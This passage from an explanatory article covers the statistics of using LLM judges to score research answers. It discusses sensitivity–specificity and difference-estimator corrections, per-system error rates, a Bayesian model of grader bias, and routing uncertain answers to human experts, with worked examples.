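| 8 | 90% | 51% |
| 10 | 92% | 61% |

Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval formula that accounts for this uncertainty. Even if the judge has marked enough of the second system's criteria to make the 80% exact, the interval around 51% runs from about 25% to 74%. For the first system it runs from about 85% to 97%, and clustering would widen both intervals.

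With even fewer failures, the correction can produce impossible values. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* applied it to a film catalogue with only three labelled examples of titles outside the catalogue, and three of the four corrected shares were below zero.

The correction magnifies error much less when the judge is accurate. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, a judge that decided whether two review comments were similar had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. Youden's J was 0.84, so the correction turned each point of error into only 1.2 points. The researchers resampled whole papers to calculate their intervals. However, they measured the judge's error rates on pairs that included AI reviews and had to assume that the same rates applied to pairs of human comments.

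A team can reduce the uncertainty by collecting more expert-marked failures, which it should look for in weaker answers rather than among the criteria the judge marked unmet. If experts checked only those criteria, the judge would already have marked every failure they confirmed, and its specificity would appear to be 100%.

### How much expert work does a judge save?

Chen and colleagues prove that the difference estimator is more precise than the sensitivity–specificity correction in large samples. The 200-criterion table shows how much more precise it can be. The figures below are for a case in which the judge has marked a very large number of criteria from the same system and the expert's 200 criteria are a random, unclustered sample.

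| Method | Margin of error around 90% | Expert marks that would give the same precision alone |
|---|---|---|
| Expert marks only | ±4.2 points | 200 |
| Difference estimator | ±3.6 points | 267 |
| Sensitivity–specificity correction | ±6.6 points | 80 |

This judge agreed with the expert on 93% of criteria, but even unlimited use of it adds only as much precision as 67 more expert marks. With the second correction, the team would do better to ignore the judge. A low limit on the judge's benefit may be hard to avoid. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that no correction can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half if the judge is no more capable than the system it scores.

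The sensitivity–specificity correction can carry over to a different mix of good and bad answers, as Lee and colleagues emphasize, but the difference estimator can't. If the team applied the first system's gap of −5 points to the second system, it would get 75% instead of 51%. Only expert marks on the second system can show whether the judge's error rates or its average gap stayed the same, and therefore which figure is closer.

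### When one correction doesn't fit two systems

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly a shared correction can go wrong. Fiedler compared two small, older models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher. One of the judges, Mistral Large, was fairly poor at telling Qwen's right answers from its wrong ones (J = 0.38) and close to useless at doing so for Gemma (J = 0.09).

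| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's marks, uncorrected | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Same sensitivity and specificity for both | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate sensitivity and specificity | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Separate PPI++ corrections | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong conclusion much worse and gave an interval far from the true value. Using separate error rates avoided this false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ identified the better model but overstated its lead.

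Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J for each system, with confidence intervals, and weakening the claim if J is low or differs between systems. Those checks are necessary but don't guarantee a good result. On mathematics questions, J was moderate and did not differ clearly between the two models. The models were almost exactly tied, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

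For research answers, it is therefore safest to have experts score a random sample from every system and to correct each system's judge scores separately. If that costs too much, the team can still publish the judge's scores, but it shouldn't claim that small differences between systems are real.

### A statistical model of judge and human scores

Corrections adjust an average without explaining why the judge and the experts differ. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, propose a model that estimates several causes at once. In simplified form:

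underlying score = baseline + grader + system + question + (grader × system) + (grader × question)

Each term is a number that the model estimates from all the scores together. The grader term measures how high a judge or an expert scores in general. The grader × system term measures whether a grader scores one system especially high, as a judge might do for models from its own family. The grader × question term shows whether graders disagree more on particular questions. The model also estimates the cut-off points that turn the underlying score into a mark from 1 to 10, so the step from 4 to 5 can differ in size from the step from 9 to 10.

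The Bayesian method starts with a broad range of plausible values for each term and uses the data to narrow it, so the result is a range of probable values rather than a single figure. With several experts and several judges, the model can treat the experts as one group and the judges as another. The estimate for a grader who scored only a few answers then draws partly on data from the rest of the group.

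This separates consistent bias from erratic scoring, which a single agreement coefficient can't do. In one of Dubois and colleagues' examples, Krippendorff's alpha was below zero but rose substantially after they removed each grader's general generosity or severity. The graders had mostly agreed about which answers were better but used the scale differently. Differences in scale use are much easier to correct than random disagreement.

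Dubois and colleagues also suggest fixing in advance a range of differences that are too small to matter. If all the probable values for the difference between the judge and the experts fall inside that range, the two count as equivalent in practice. Their conventional range is ±0.18 on the model's internal scale. A difference of 0.18 would turn a pass rate of 50% into 54.5%, which would be too large an error for some benchmarks. A team should therefore set the range according to how much error is acceptable for its own purpose rather than use the convention.

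All the examples in *Skewed Score* use simulated data, so they show that the model can recover patterns the researchers built in, not that judges have those patterns. The model also can't detect a mistake that every grader makes. If the experts and the judge all undervalue good answers to one question, the question will look hard.

### Sending uncertain answers to experts

A team that can't afford experts for every answer can send them the ones for which the judge's score varies when the scoring is repeated. *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review* (Korthals, Akrong and colleagues, 2026) tested a procedure of this kind, called SURE, on 46 students' answers to 130 programming and open questions. Three small models scored every answer 20 times. The most frequent score became the grade, and its share of the 20 runs became the measure of certainty. Answers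 below a certainty threshold went to a human grader.

Korthals and colleagues chose the threshold on the first assignment and tested it on the other four, a separation that HelpBench lacked. SURE improved accuracy and saved 40% to 90% of the manual grading time. However, the researchers simulated the regrading by replacing each uncertain score with one that a human grader had already given. They then treated the most common score among those same graders as the correct one. The human scores were therefore partly compared with themselves, which makes the regrading look better than it would with outside experts.

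*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) shows the trade-off on short science answers. Qwen 2.5 72B, a 2024 model, graded each answer ten times and withheld a grade if too few runs agreed. The table compares the loosest and strictest agreement thresholds. Its last column is calculated from the paper's figures.

| Grading scheme | Answers graded by the model | Accuracy on those answers | Wrong grades left unchecked, as a share of all answers |
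|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or incorrect | 98.2% → 85.6% | 77.4% → 81.1% | 22% → 16% |
| Five categories | 92.8% → 54.0% | 59.3% → 64.1% | 38% → 19% |

The strictest threshold withheld additional answers that were harder, since the model had graded only about 52% of them correctly under either scheme. But most of the wrong grades in the simpler scheme remained, because the model had given them consistently. With five categories, people would have to grade 46% of the answers, and about a third of the model's remaining grades would still be wrong.

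Running the judge more times won't expose such errors. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings by the same judge carried as much information as one to two independent ratings. A judge can also be consistent because its bias is consistent. In *Reliability without Validity*, two judges gave nearly the same results when rerun, although the order of the two answers they compared strongly affected their choice.

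Using different judges helps less when they make the same mistakes. Kohli had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. Their errors overlapped so much that the nine votes were equivalent to about two independent ones. All nine gave the same verdict on 319 of 1,000 items, and 29 of those verdicts differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. A rule that sends an item to an expert only when the judges disagree would have missed all 29. Some of these items may be debatable, and the task is very different from grading research answers, but unanimous errors could be at least as common where specialist knowledge is scarce.

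The remedy is to have experts also score a random sample of the answers the judge is confident about. Suppose a judge is uncertain about 200 of 1,000 answers and confident about the other 800. Experts score all 200 uncertain answers and a random 80 of the confident ones. They give the uncertain answers an average of 5.0. The judge's average for the 800 confident answers is 7.2, but the experts score their sample of 80 on average 0.4 points lower than the judge did.

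corrected mean = 0.2 × 5.0 + 0.8 × (7.2 − 0.4) = 6.4

Without those 80 extra scores, the team would have reported 6.8, with an error larger than the 0.3 points it had decided to accept.
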